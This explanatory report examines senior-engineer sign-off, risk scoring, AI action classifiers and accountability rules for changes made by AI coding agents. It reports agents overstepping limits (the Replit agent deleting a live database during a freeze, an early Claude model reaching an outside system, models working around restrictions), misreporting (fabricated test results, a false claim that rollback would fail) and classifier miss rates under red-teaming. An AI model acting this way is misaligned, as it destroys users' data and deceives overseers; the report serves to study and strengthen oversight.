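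The flat revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied is better evidence for the optimistic view, because it suggests that a company can greatly increase its reviewers' workload without an obvious rise in failures. But the number of reviewers at that company grew, so the people who knew its systems had not left in a layoff. A steady revert rate on three times as many pull requests also means about three times as many reverted changes.

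Automated review could also shorten human review. If a tool reliably finds the routine faults, a senior engineer might need only 16 minutes to find the rest, and eight reviewers could do the work of ten. But a team that is simply hurrying could also finish each review in 16 minutes, so no one could tell from review time alone whether the tool is helping.

Some departures may do little harm. Amazon's January cuts in Washington included many managers, in line with its stated aim of reducing layers. DORA's findings on outside approval suggest that losing an approver who does not know the system might speed up releases without letting more faults through. However, the 90-day reset relied on directors and vice-presidents to audit changes to production code, and with fewer managers, each has more changes to audit.

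A company that expects AI to make up for lost reviewers should test whether it does before the layoffs. It could plant the same kinds of faults in changes reviewed by ten engineers working as usual and by eight using the new tools, then compare how many each group finds. After the layoffs, it would no longer have the larger team for comparison, and some of the people who could have designed realistic faults would have left.

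## Limiting human review to the riskiest changes

A team that has lost reviewers can exempt some changes from sign-off without much harm, provided those changes are safe. Companies use fixed rules, statistical scores and AI reviewers to try to identify the safe changes. They can also limit the damage a faulty change does once it is live.

### Sorting with fixed rules

Four properties largely determine how dangerous a change is: its blast radius, reversibility, data sensitivity and novelty. Reversibility is whether the company can restore the earlier state, and how quickly. Data sensitivity is high when a change touches customer records, payments or passwords. Novelty is high when the company has little experience with that kind of change, or with the agent proposing it.

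Software can estimate most of these properties from the computed plan, the names of the changed files and a list of critical systems. It can estimate novelty from records of earlier changes. The rule should be based on a change's most dangerous property rather than an average of all of them. The edit that turned on database encryption was one line long and looked routine, so an average might have rated it safe even though the plan would have deleted the database.

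After Atlassian found a pattern of severe incidents that began with a change, it started running automatic checks on pull requests that alter infrastructure. Engineers can release new application code to a few users first, but a database upgrade is harder to release in stages or roll back.

A simpler rule is to choose changes for review by the system they affect, as Amazon did when it applied its 90-day reset to Tier-1 services. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats correcting a comment the same as deleting a table if both changes are in the same system.

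### Predicting severe incidents at Meta

Meta used to limit or suspend code changes at busy times such as Black Friday. Later, its experts chose particular parts of the code to freeze. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), this method needed constant updating and blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a sensitive file. Meta replaced it with a score that estimates how likely each change is to cause a severe incident.

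The first scoring model used logistic regression, a statistical method that weights several facts about a change, adds them up and converts the total, *s*, into a probability:

probability of a severe incident = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The facts include how many files the change touches, whether those files contributed to an earlier incident, whether they belong to a critical service, and how many changes the author has made before. Past incidents determine how much each fact counts. Meta then tried a language model it had trained on its own code changes, including some that had caused severe incidents. This model reads the code itself, along with the change's title and the author's test plan.

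The researchers tested both models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused severe incidents. They counted how many of the 305 each model would have blocked.

| Share of changes blocked | Incidents captured by logistic regression | Incidents captured by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model did almost as well in another part of the company. These results are out of date, since the model was based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

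Even the better model mostly flagged changes that caused no severe incident. Blocking 10 per cent of changes would have stopped about 18,100 to capture 129 harmful ones, or one in 140. A reviewer might still have missed the faults in those 129. Meta's changes normally go through code review and tests before release, so the faults behind these 305 incidents had probably escaped one reviewer already. A second reviewer might well catch fewer than 60 per cent of them.

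### Later work on risk scores

Meta has since made its score part of its everyday review process and says the score has helped to end major code freezes. A 2026 paper on Meta's automated review system describes the score as tuned for results such as flagging 10 per cent of changes while catching 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. Catching 60 per cent would be a clear improvement on 42.3 per cent, but the paper gives the figures as an example, not as a test result.

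Other companies have built similar models. Spinellis and van Deursen (2026) describe one at a large international bank. Financial regulation required the bank to be able to audit the model and explain its scores. A language model that reads code may predict better than a simple formula but is harder to explain to a regulator.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) uses 377 incident reports from Amazon's Prime Video in which engineers identified the change responsible. About 5 per cent of the changes that reached production led to such an incident, compared with 0.17 per cent in Meta's test. Much of the gap is probably because Meta counted only severe incidents. A company therefore can't use another's figures to decide how many changes to review. The illustrative team's 5 per cent looks less pessimistic next to Prime Video's rate, which covers only changes that had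 already reached production.

A risk score is useful even if a company exempts no changes from review. *DRS-OSS* (2025), which presents an open-source scoring tool, lists three uses: sending the riskiest changes to reviewers first, choosing which tests to run, and blocking the riskiest share of changes. Reordering the review queue is the safest use to start with, because a wrong score then only delays a review.

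### A trial of extra reviewers

Meta has also tested whether extra review of risky changes alters what engineers do. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes, all from the riskiest 5 per cent. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, software assigned an additional reviewer and warned engineers who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. Engineers could override the warning by giving a reason, or clear it by adding a plan for a safe rollback.

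With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13 per cent more changes, and 9.6 per cent more changes ended up scoring below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote about 6 per cent more comments. The extra review lengthened the time from submission to release by only 0.45 per cent.

The trial did not measure incidents. A lower score may mean that authors made a change safer, or that they learned what lowers the score. Meta's original formula counted files, for example, so splitting a change in two could give each half a lower score without altering what went live. The time reviewers spent looking at each change rose by less than 1 per cent, which suggests that the additional reviewers added little careful reading.

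A second trial, on 5,372 changes, compared a new method of choosing the extra reviewer with the old one. The new method favoured people who had recently worked with the author and the affected files, regardless of grade. The reviewers it chose commented about 10 per cent more and approved about 8 per cent more changes than those chosen by the old method. The result fits the view that knowledge of the system matters more than seniority, although more approvals do not mean more faults found.

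### Changes that no person reviews

Meta also uses the score to let safe changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Changes per developer had risen by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

RADAR first applies fixed rules, such as sending code subject to financial-reporting law to human reviewers. Meta's coding agent follows standard instructions for each type of task, such as removing unused code, and RADAR checks each type's record over the previous 60 days. To pass this check, a task type must have produced enough changes to judge, caused no incidents and had few reverts. People review new types of task until those types have a record.

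The change must then score among the safest 20 per cent, or the safest 50 per cent if the task type has a strong record. For changes that people submit, the default is the safest 5 per cent. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and approves the change only if it rates its confidence at eight out of ten or higher and can put every part of the change in a safe category. Approved changes from agents wait for a set time before release, so a person can still reject them.

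RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Engineers reverted its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail anyway, so neither figure shows that automated review is as good as human review. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused 11.5 per cent of severe incidents, which was already only about an eighth as many as the riskier half caused. RADAR's other filters could explain much of the remaining difference. A fair test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

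Adams and colleagues say that experts examined all the incidents. Their footnote on this is loosely worded, but it seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. If so, skipping human review did not cause these incidents. The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

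### Classifiers that judge an agent's actions

RADAR assesses finished changes, but agents also run commands while making them. Claude Code's automated check sorts agents' actions partly by whether they can be reversed. According to Anthropic, it allows actions that only read files, as well as edits inside the project, because engineers can undo those edits. An AI classifier examines the rest, including most shell commands and any connection to outside services.

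The classifier works in two stages. On the 52 real cases described earlier, the fast first stage missed 6.6 per cent, and it flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecks what the first has flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises the miss rate to 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

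For a production system, a company might prefer to have a person review everything the first stage flags. At the rates above, reviewers would get about 85 unnecessary prompts for every 1,000 ordinary actions, whereas the full check would wrongly block four. With that many prompts, reviewers might soon stop reading them.

The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of Claude Code's automated check | Harmful actions missed |
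|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Obvious dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Deliberately vague requests about running systems | 81% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check and originally succeeded 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic strengthened the check in response. In an independent study summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude vague requests for jobs such as restarting a service or cleaning up branches. The check missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones.

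The published rates imply that a fixed rule let 51 of those 115 actions through before they reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have stopped them. The researchers designed the requests to be ambiguous, so the 81 per cent figure can't be generalised to ordinary use. But people do give vague instructions during an outage, when a wrong command can do the most damage.

Classifiers are also less reliable when the text of a command does not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but can delete the source code if someone has written the project's build file differently. In one of the paper's benchmarks, agents caused harm in 19.7 per cent of tasks with no approval system, and in 14.8 to 18.8 per cent with systems that judged only text.

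The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects. An AI approver then compares those effects with the user's request. The harm rate fell to 6.7 per cent. In a second benchmark, the researchers paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command. The approver blocked 62 per cent of the harmless tasks without the record of effects and 1 per cent with it. With the record, it still stopped the harmful command in 84 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Approval took about three seconds.

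These results strengthen the case for showing human reviewers the computed effect of a change. But Caper works on a small, isolated workspace. A production system constantly exchanges data with other services, so a trial run either affects those services or misses some of the change's effects.

### When reviewing fewer changes stops more harm

Suppose a company sends people only the riskiest 15 per cent of changes, and these contain 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful changes they see, they stop 48 per cent of all harmful changes:

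share of harmful changes stopped = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

For the illustrative team, selective review means reading 36 changes a week instead of 240. At 20 minutes each, that takes 12 hours instead of 80. Reviewers see 9.6 of the 12 harmful changes and stop about 5.8, so 6.2 go live. Reviewing everything would let through 4.8 at a 60 per cent catch rate, but it would stop fewer harmful changes than selective review if its catch rate fell below 48 per cent.

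Each week, selective review lets through 1.4 more harmful changes than reviewing all 240, but it saves 68 hours of senior engineers' time. However, the eight engineers who shortened their reviews after the layoffs might catch only 48 per cent of harmful changes. At that rate, hurrying through all 240 changes would stop no more harm than reading 36 well-chosen ones properly.

The last column below also gives the catch rate that full review would need in order to do equally well.

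| Changes reviewed | Share of harmful changes they contain | Catch rate | Share of harmful changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 15% | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 15% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 15% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 42.3%, as in Meta's 2024 test | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 60%, as in Meta's 2026 example | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 88.5%, as in Meta's 2024 test | 60% | 53% |

The weakest assumption is that 15 per cent of changes contain 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Abreu and colleagues did not test a 15 per cent cut-off, but their other results imply that the language model would have captured between 48 and 58 per cent of incidents at that level, assuming that harmful changes become less common further down the ranking. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the harmful changes they saw, they would stop only 29 to 35 per cent of the harm, and even a hurried review of every change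 could stop more. A company should test its own ranking on past incidents before it exempts any changes from review.

Selective review might raise the catch rate, because reviewers would have more time for each change and harmful changes would be more common among those they review. About 27 per cent of the team's 36 selected changes would be harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all 240. That is slightly above the 25 per cent that Becker and colleagues reached by adding targets to their visual search task, and the team would reach it without planting faults.

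However, reviewers would need to catch 75 per cent of the harmful changes they see to match full review at 60 per cent. The coding experiments give little reason to expect this, since participants found only about half the faults despite having plenty of time and many faults to find.

The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the other 85 per cent of changes. If ordinary colleagues or an AI reviewer caught half of the harmful changes in that group, the total share caught would rise from 48 to 58 per cent, almost as good as having senior engineers read everything. Senior sign-off for the riskiest changes therefore works best as an addition to ordinary review.

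Counting harmful changes also gives a broken button the same weight as a deleted database. If the selected changes account for 95 per cent of the potential losses and reviewers prevent 60 per cent of those, they prevent 57 per cent of the total. The fixed rules on reversibility and blast radius are useful because they select changes by how much damage they could do, while most scores estimate how likely a change is to fail.

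### Limiting damage without a reviewer

Other safeguards work even when nobody has noticed the fault. Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs, known as least privilege, can stop it from deleting production data. Deletion protection is a cloud setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, so it helps only if the agent's account cannot change it.

Backups belong in a separate account that neither the agent nor its operator can use. If the same account can delete both the database and its backups, one mistake can destroy everything. The team should also practise restoring the backups, because an untested backup may be incomplete. An agent can experiment on a copy in a test environment, provided the copy has its own passwords and no route to the live system.

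A staged rollout with automatic rollback limits both how many users a fault reaches and how long it lasts. A fault that affects 2 per cent of users for one hour does a three-hundredth of the damage of the same fault affecting everyone for six hours. Staged rollout works well for a faulty price calculation, which an agent with permission to edit the code could easily introduce. It does not help with a deleted database, where permissions and backups matter instead.

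### The Replit deletion

Replit runs an online service where people build software with an AI agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records that the deletion happened during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent also reportedly fabricated test results. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

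Separating the development and production databases would have mattered most. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access to delete live data. The Stack quotes Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, as saying that the company had begun separating the two automatically "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, and for most apps the agent can view production data only through a read-only copy.

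Backups also mattered because they can make a data loss temporary. Masad said Replit had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. With clear instructions for restoring data, Lemkin would not have had to rely on the agent's false answer.

Lemkin would surely have refused the deletion if the agent had asked, so an approval gate could have prevented it. But the gate would have had to control the agent's access to the database, and a company with that control can withhold permission to delete without needing a senior engineer to be available.

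### A test with an unintended internet connection

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this case and three similar ones.

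Human approval of each command would probably not have helped, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability and a reviewer who also believed the targets were simulated would have had no reason to refuse. The important limit was a network block outside the model's control, checked before each test to confirm that it worked.

Anthropic was slow to find the problem by reviewing logs afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but left out the transcripts containing the January case, which Anthropic came across in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts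 a person.

### Where these limits fail

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a password. Wu and colleagues tested a system that shows an agent what its command has changed and lets the agent undo it. On their first benchmark, harm remained in 21.2 per cent of tasks with this system, no better than the 19.7 per cent with no approval at all, partly because the agent couldn't take back a password it had already sent. Irreversible actions need a check before they happen, so they should get priority for human review.

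Restoring data can also come too late. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can return a production database to any point in the last seven days. If a fault corrupts records unnoticed for eight days, every version they can restore will contain corrupted records. Even restoring within the seven days would erase valid orders placed after the restore point.

Risk-scoring models are trained on past incidents, so they can miss new kinds of failure. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse over time and need retraining. Agents make this more likely because they can produce changes unlike any in the training data. Sending unfamiliar types of change to a person, as RADAR does, is a sensible precaution.

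Spot checks of exempt changes reveal such gaps slowly. On the illustrative team, the 204 exempt changes a week would include 2.4 harmful ones. If engineers checked ten at random each week and caught 60 per cent of the harmful ones, they would find one about every 14 weeks. The team would learn faster by checking how it had ranked each change that later caused an incident.

Agents may also violate limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. Companies should therefore enforce limits outside the agent and treat repeated blocked attempts as a warning. Claude Code, for example, switches from automated checks to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

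Exempting routine changes may also leave senior engineers knowing less about how the system has changed, an effect that incident rates don't show. Adams and colleagues note that code review spreads knowledge among engineers and that automation reduces this benefit. Some faults in a risky change are visible only to a reviewer who knows how the rest of the system has changed.

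## Who is responsible for an approved change, and what the rules demand

A senior engineer's sign-off can prevent harm, because the engineer may refuse the change. It can also assign responsibility, because it records who must answer for the change once it is live. The company has that record even when a harmful change gets through, so a sign-off rule can assign responsibility without preventing any harm.

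On the illustrative team, agents propose 12 harmful changes a week, or 600 in a 50-week year. If the senior engineers approved everything unread, the log would still show who approved each one. If they caught 60 per cent, they would approve 240 harmful changes a year, or 24 each. Deletion protection, by contrast, can save a database without making anyone answerable for it.

The number of harmful changes an engineer has approved is a poor measure of how well they review. Someone who reviews 40 changes a week and catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones approves about 40 harmful changes a year. A colleague who reviews ten a week and catches only 30 per cent approves about 18. A company that punished engineers for each harmful change they approved would punish the better reviewer more.

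### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people take the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. The term compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they were misled when they inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged before the accident. Yet a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and early headlines blamed human error.

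The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had enough information to recover from a stall. But ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, leaving them to fly manually, and one alarm followed another. Late in the descent, the stall alarm also came back whenever they lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

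Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

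One of Elish's examples closely resembles a sign-off rule. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by using the turn signal. The driver would then have approved the manoeuvre, even if the software had failed to detect something.

Elish writes about how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. The cases illustrate a pattern but cannot show how common it is, and Elish describes an exception. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that a company should not name a culprit in the first days after an outage.

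A senior engineer has more control than these operators in one respect, because a change does nothing until someone approves it. A pilot has to act within minutes, but an engineer who does not understand a change can refuse it. JOLT Digest, published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the law cannot make a disengaged supervisor react when a system fails. That objection applies more to people who watch an agent run than to people who review a finished change.

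But a reviewer can be as badly informed as the operators at Three Mile Island. It would be fair to blame an engineer who had 25 minutes to review a plan that listed "1 to destroy" and ignored it, but not one who saw only that a job called "deploy" was waiting, or whose manager had made clear that refusals were unwelcome.

Amazon's account of the Kiro deletion partly fits Elish's description. Quinn accuses the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect an AI tool, because it blamed user error for a deletion the agent chose. But Amazon did not name the engineer, who had let the agent work on a live system. It also blamed the access controls, which someone else may have configured. "User error" is misleading mainly because it covers both the person who ran the agent and whoever gave that person such broad permissions.

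### Liability laundering

IBM similarly warned in 2026 that merely putting a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", and called for people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, according to The Next Web. On this view, executives decide what an agent may do, how many changes each engineer must review and how quickly, but the approval makes an outage look like one engineer's mistake.

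The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that people can obscure their moral responsibility by inserting technology into their decisions, as when a manager blames an algorithm for rejecting an applicant. A sign-off rule can instead shift blame from the people who chose the machine to an employee who approved its work.

Automated oversight can also shield companies from blame. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission discussion site, uses IBM's phrase for companies that buy an AI governance product and present its clean compliance report as proof of safety. Replacing the reviewer with software would therefore not solve the problem if nobody tests whether the software finds faults.

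SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies Elish's idea to the common advice that every agent should have one human owner. In a panel of AI experts it describes, 72 per cent agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist called that approach "blame laundering with better vocabulary". But naming an owner can also shift blame to an employee who did not design the agent, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it.

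IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, and two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells products for controlling AI, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. These executives can at least change the budget, the tools or the number of reviewers, which an engineer with a queue of changes usually cannot.

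The law limits how far a company can blame the agent. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not cover a shop's lost orders. AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. None of these laws requires a person to approve a change, although a company might cite its approvals as evidence that it took care.

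### Amazon's alternative

Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security proposes "accountability end to end", under which whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does, including an outage caused by a script nobody approved. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. According to The Next Web, the aim is to make employees think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to use them.

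One approach is to hold the deployer responsible, since that person makes real choices, which may include the agent's task, its permissions and whether it works on a copy or the live system. A reviewer who sees the result an hour later has fewer options. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* places responsibility higher up. When people only monitor an agent, it holds accountable whoever approved the use of agents and of any automated systems that govern them. The two approaches agree if that person also deploys the agent. They differ if a director approves a tool for the whole company and a junior engineer starts it.

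Deployers do not need to foresee an agent's exact action if they can foresee the type of action. Anyone who knows Brandwine's database example can predict that an agent with permission to delete might do so, and can remove the permission. It is much harder to predict that an agent will draw a false conclusion from one outdated wiki page.

The effect of responsibility depends on how likely the deployer thinks an outage is. Suppose that limiting an agent's permissions takes an hour, costs $88 at the rate in DORA's calculator, and would prevent a $400,000 outage. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of that outage is above about one in 4,500. A deployer who weighs the company's full loss but thinks the chance is one in 10,000 will skip it. If the true chance is one in 100, skipping it costs the company $4,000 on average.

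Holding the deployer responsible for the outage gives them more to lose, but it does not correct their estimate of the risk. A severe enough penalty would make even this deployer spend the hour, but it would also lead people to take many useless precautions or stop using agents. Telling deployers how often agents with similar permissions have caused trouble would correct the estimate directly.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI reduces users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. If that applies to agents, recording an approver's name in a log may change behaviour less than managers expect. Amazon has not published a comparison of outages before and after it adopted its approach, so the effect of that approach is unknown.

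Pressure from management can weaken the effect further. An engineer whose employer sets a goal for using agents, as Amazon did for Kiro, has less choice about deploying one. It would be unfair to hold that engineer solely responsible for a type of failure the company already knew about. The managers who set the goal and the team that sets the default permissions should answer for those decisions.

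Amazon supplements accountability with fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine adds that agents behave much better when they learn why an action is forbidden, for example because it would disrupt the live service, although he gives no figures. These measures can work when the deployer has not foreseen the problem.

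### The case for a named approver

There are still reasons to name an approver when the deployer is held responsible. If a whole team approves a change, each member can assume that someone else checked it. IBM's *AI decision-making* warns that shared accountability often leads to no accountability. It also revisits a 1979 IBM training manual's statement that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. A named engineer knows that colleagues will ask about the change if it fails, and so has a reason to question it before approving it.

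Sign-off works only if the approver has the authority to refuse. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review under which the reviewer would need the authority and competence to overrule the machine, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, prohibits obstructing or disabling the mechanisms through which people control AI. The article's interpretation, which is untested, is that a company might break this law by letting its reviewers' judgement deteriorate.

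At a software company, a reviewer has authority if their refusal stops a change until they withdraw the refusal or someone more senior overrules it. Anyone who overrules a refusal should sign the change and take responsibility for it. Reviewers also need to be able to refuse because they lack time or information, without having to prove that the change is faulty. Otherwise the company makes them responsible for uncertainty that it didn't let them resolve.

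A signature also gives investigators somebody to question, but they need to know more than who signed. Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, says companies should be able to answer questions about an agent's work, including who authorised the whole transaction, who gave consent while it ran, and whether the agent did only what its configuration allowed. Slocum writes for IBM, which sells software for managing identities and access, but an outage investigation would need the same answers.

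*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) argues that, under EU law, those who must explain a decision often lack the evidence to do so. According to the paper, the law increasingly establishes which organisation has a legal duty, but not whether that organisation can reconstruct what happened. A company that buys an agent from a vendor could face the same difficulty if the vendor keeps the detailed records.

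The company should therefore save what the reviewer saw, including the computed plan, the test results and the agent's summary, along with any questions and objections and the number of other changes waiting. This record can protect the reviewer. In the database example, it would show whether the gate had displayed the planned deletion or only the line about encryption.

Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews of outages, which look for weaknesses in the system so that engineers will admit mistakes freely. A company can name an approver and still follow this practice if it treats that person as the first person to ask about what happened. Approvers who expect punishment have a reason to approve only trivial changes or to keep their doubts out of the record.

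### Government and industry standards

Standards for change control are older than AI agents, and they differ on whether a person has to approve a change. NIST SP 800-53 is the US standards agency's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use it for their information systems, except national security systems, and other organisations may adopt it. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types with security and privacy in mind, approve or reject it, and keep records. NIST includes CM-3 in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones.

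Two optional additions are closer to senior sign-off. CM-5(4) requires two people for changes to components the organisation selects, and AC-3(2) requires two people to approve selected commands or other actions, which could include deleting a production database. NIST's guidance on CM-5(4) says that both people should have the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and that both are accountable for it. It does not mention seniority. Neither addition is in any of the three baselines, so most systems can meet their baseline without them.

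NIST covers separation of duties in a related but distinct control, AC-5. It requires an organisation to identify which duties different people should perform and to set their access accordingly. This makes it harder for one person to misuse the system, but the requirement can be met even if the second person never reads the change and so finds no faults in it.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data, and systems that could affect the security of that data. Under version 4.0.1, a company must review its custom software for security weaknesses before release, using either people or automated tools. If people do the review, they must not have written the code and must know about code review and secure coding, and management must also review and approve the changes before release.

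Only this standard mentions rank, and it refers to managers, not senior engineers. A manager who cannot read the code could give the approval. The rule about authors also fits agents poorly, because an engineer who asked an agent to write the code might claim to be an independent reviewer.

PCI DSS has a separate rule for all changes to production systems within its scope. The company must document the reason for the change and its effect on security, get documented approval from authorised parties, test the change, and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if it fails. A company that uses an automated tool for code review therefore still needs this approval. But an auditor can confirm that an approval exists far more easily than they can confirm that the approver examined the change.

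Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their limits, recognise automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the same three qualities, which are distinct from seniority.

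Most changes to production systems fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. An AI system that acts as a safety component in a power network could therefore be high-risk, but an agent that edits an online shop's checkout code is not high-risk merely because a mistake would be expensive. If an engineer uses a coding agent to modify a recruitment system, the Act regulates the recruitment system, and a substantial modification may require a new assessment of whether the system complies.

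The high-risk rules do not apply yet. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The EU postponed the dates in an amendment adopted in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

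| Rule | Where it applies | Human approval of changes | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Most US federal information systems | The organisation must approve controlled changes; two people are necessary only where it selects dual authorisation | Not required; dual authorisation calls for relevant skill |
| PCI DSS | Systems that handle card data or affect its security | Authorised parties must approve production changes; tools may review the code | Management must approve code that people have reviewed |
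| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not generally required; people must be able to override and stop the system | Not required; overseers need competence, training and authority |

The requirement for a senior engineer comes from management advice instead. Wharton, for example, recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. It says Amazon introduced such a rule, which Amazon denies. A company can adopt the recommendation but cannot cite any of the standards in the table to justify it.

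Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, advises companies to decide in advance when an agent needs a person's approval, such as before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), a Software Architecture Gathering conference listing, summarises the framework's idea of human control as understanding, the ability to intervene, and traceability. A signature by itself provides only traceability. The framework also recommends checking regularly that human oversight still works, which for a sign-off rule would mean measuring the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch as well as counting approvals.
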